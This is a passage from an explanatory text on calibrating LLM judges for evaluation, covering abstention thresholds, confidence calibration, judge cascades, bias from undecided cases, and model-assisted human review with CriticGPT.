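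Suppose the evaluator will accept 10% disagreement. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 calibration items and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. Allowing for chance, with a 10% risk of error, the true rate could be almost 9%, so this threshold is acceptable. At the next threshold, it decides 300 items and disagrees on 27, or 9%. The true rate could now be above 11%, so the evaluator goes back to the previous threshold.

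When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold for Chatbot Arena votes using the raw disagreement rate, with no allowance for chance, only 54% of runs reached the target of 85% agreement. With their full procedure, which includes the allowance, 91% did. The procedure guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce a threshold that meets the target, as long as the new items resemble the calibration items.

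The method also needs a good measure of confidence, because judges' confidence tends to be higher than their actual rate of agreement with people. Jung and colleagues gave the judge up to five sets of example human verdicts and averaged the probabilities it assigned with each set. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 22 points to 9.5.

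A cascade saved money by passing unclear cases from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. With a target of 85% agreement with people, the three judges decided 63% of the Arena comparisons, and only 17.5% of those needed GPT-4. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. On a set of summaries, with a 90% target, the cascade decided 56% of cases.

Jung and colleagues' system leaves the remaining cases undecided. In a hybrid evaluation, people would judge them. If the system decides 63% of comparisons, people would judge 3,700 of every 10,000. People also tend to disagree more on these cases. In a sample with several human verdicts per item, an average of 82% of people agreed with the majority on undecided cases, compared with 90% on decided ones. Many of the undecided cases will therefore probably need more than one rater.

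Dropping the undecided cases would take less work but could bias the result. Dorner and colleagues point out that whether a judge abstains may be related to how well the system performs. If the judge abstains mainly when System B makes a subtle but correct objection, the score leaves out B's best answers.

The guarantee is also an average over all the decided cases. With 85% agreement, the model could be right about nearly every question on writing style and wrong about most of the hard questions on honesty. An evaluator who cares about honesty needs a separate threshold for it, set with enough honesty questions. If the evaluator uses the decided cases to compare two systems, people should still check a random sample of each system's cases, because the 15% of wrong verdicts may mostly favour one system.

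### People judging with a model's help

A model can also help people judge answers, for example by writing a critique of each one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find errors in ChatGPT's code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than people paid to review code. But it also described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

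Some of the imaginary bugs still got past the people, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these bugs could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A critique can also mislead by leaving something out. If it lists three small problems in System A's note to investors but omits the £4 loss on each box, the reader may stop looking for other problems.

This matters especially when the human verdicts are meant to correct a judge. In the PPI example with 12% disagreement, people and the judge disagreed on 24 of 200 answers. If people had seen the judge's verdict and reasons first, and had agreed with the judge on half of those 24, they would have passed 70% instead of 66%. The judge would then have seemed only 4 points too generous, and the estimate would have been 68% instead of 64%. The margin would also have shrunk from 4.8 points to 3.6, making the wrong estimate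 look more precise.

But if those people were correcting real mistakes, 68% is the better estimate. As with audit transcripts, the evaluator can check this by collecting unaided verdicts first and having a specialist settle any that change. Using a different model for the critique than for the judge also helps, but only partly, because models share errors.

All these methods treat the human verdicts in the calibration set as correct. Lee and colleagues, for instance, assume that raters don't disagree or that an agreed procedure settles their disagreements. If hurried raters miss factual errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers often did, the correction will move the judge's scores towards the same mistake. A few hundred labels cost little compared with a full human evaluation, so it makes sense to spend more on each one, giving raters time to check facts and getting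 a second opinion on difficult cases.
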